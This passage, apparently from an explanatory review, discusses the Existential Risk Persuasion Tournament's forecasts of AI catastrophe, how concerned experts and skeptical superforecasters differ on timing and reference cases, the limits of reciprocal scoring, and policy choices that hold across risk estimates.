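Other indicators mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, while the skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy seemed unlikely to change many minds. The experts' lead on the XPT's benchmark questions is therefore evidence about something neither side considered central. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether people they trusted changed their minds.

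Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics.

The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the skeptics a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making people very unhappy. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over that period, the chance of such harm before 2100 would be about 2.3%, or about 19 times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. Part of the difference comes from the wider range of harms, but the skeptics also seem to think most of the danger lies after 2100.

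The two groups also started from different past cases. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. As with Laplace's rule, the choice of past cases largely determines the estimate, and no forecasting record shows which choice is right. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

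Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues say it is still an open question how much doing better on these questions should make us trust a side's forecasts for 2100.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Karger and colleagues proposed a quicker test called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. A team asked about a pandemic in the next 25 years can get its score within days.

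The method depends on what each team thinks the other will do. If the teams can't communicate and expect each other to study the question carefully, their best strategy is to work out the most likely answer themselves. The organisers have to prevent both collusion and lazy guessing, since two teams that each expect the other to say 50% could score well without doing any work.

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. Superforecasters did better at this task than experts, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may just know what their colleagues think, which would not be a reason to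 trust their estimates of catastrophe more.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If the true risk is 3% and both teams settle on 0.4%, both get a perfect score, while a participant who knew the true figure and submitted it would do worse. The XPT's superforecasters made a shared mistake of this kind about AI benchmarks. Their median forecast was badly wrong, but someone who predicted that median exactly would have scored perfectly under this method.

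Karger and colleagues recommend treating reciprocal scores as imperfect substitutes for accuracy and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes. In short-run tests, people who scored well also tended to forecast events accurately. That link is as uncertain for events in 2100 as ordinary forecasting skill is.

### Decisions that do not depend on the exact figure

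Some decisions would be the same whichever estimate is right. One skeptic in the 2023 project argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. In surveys for the XPT, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing such risks.

The difference still matters for expensive measures. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that such a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The policy would save about a million lives on average if the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% is right, and 160 million if the concerned group's 20% is right. Either figure could justify a cheap policy, but only the second might justify a very expensive one.

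Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several plausible AI scenarios instead of relying on one probability, as military planners do for attacks they consider unlikely. They also want forecasters to estimate how particular policies would change the risk, since nobody can work out from a figure of 20% alone whether a policy would reduce it by a tenth or not at all. Alexander lists conditional questions like these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Answers to them are hard to score even over short periods, because nobody sees what would have happened under the policies that weren't tried.
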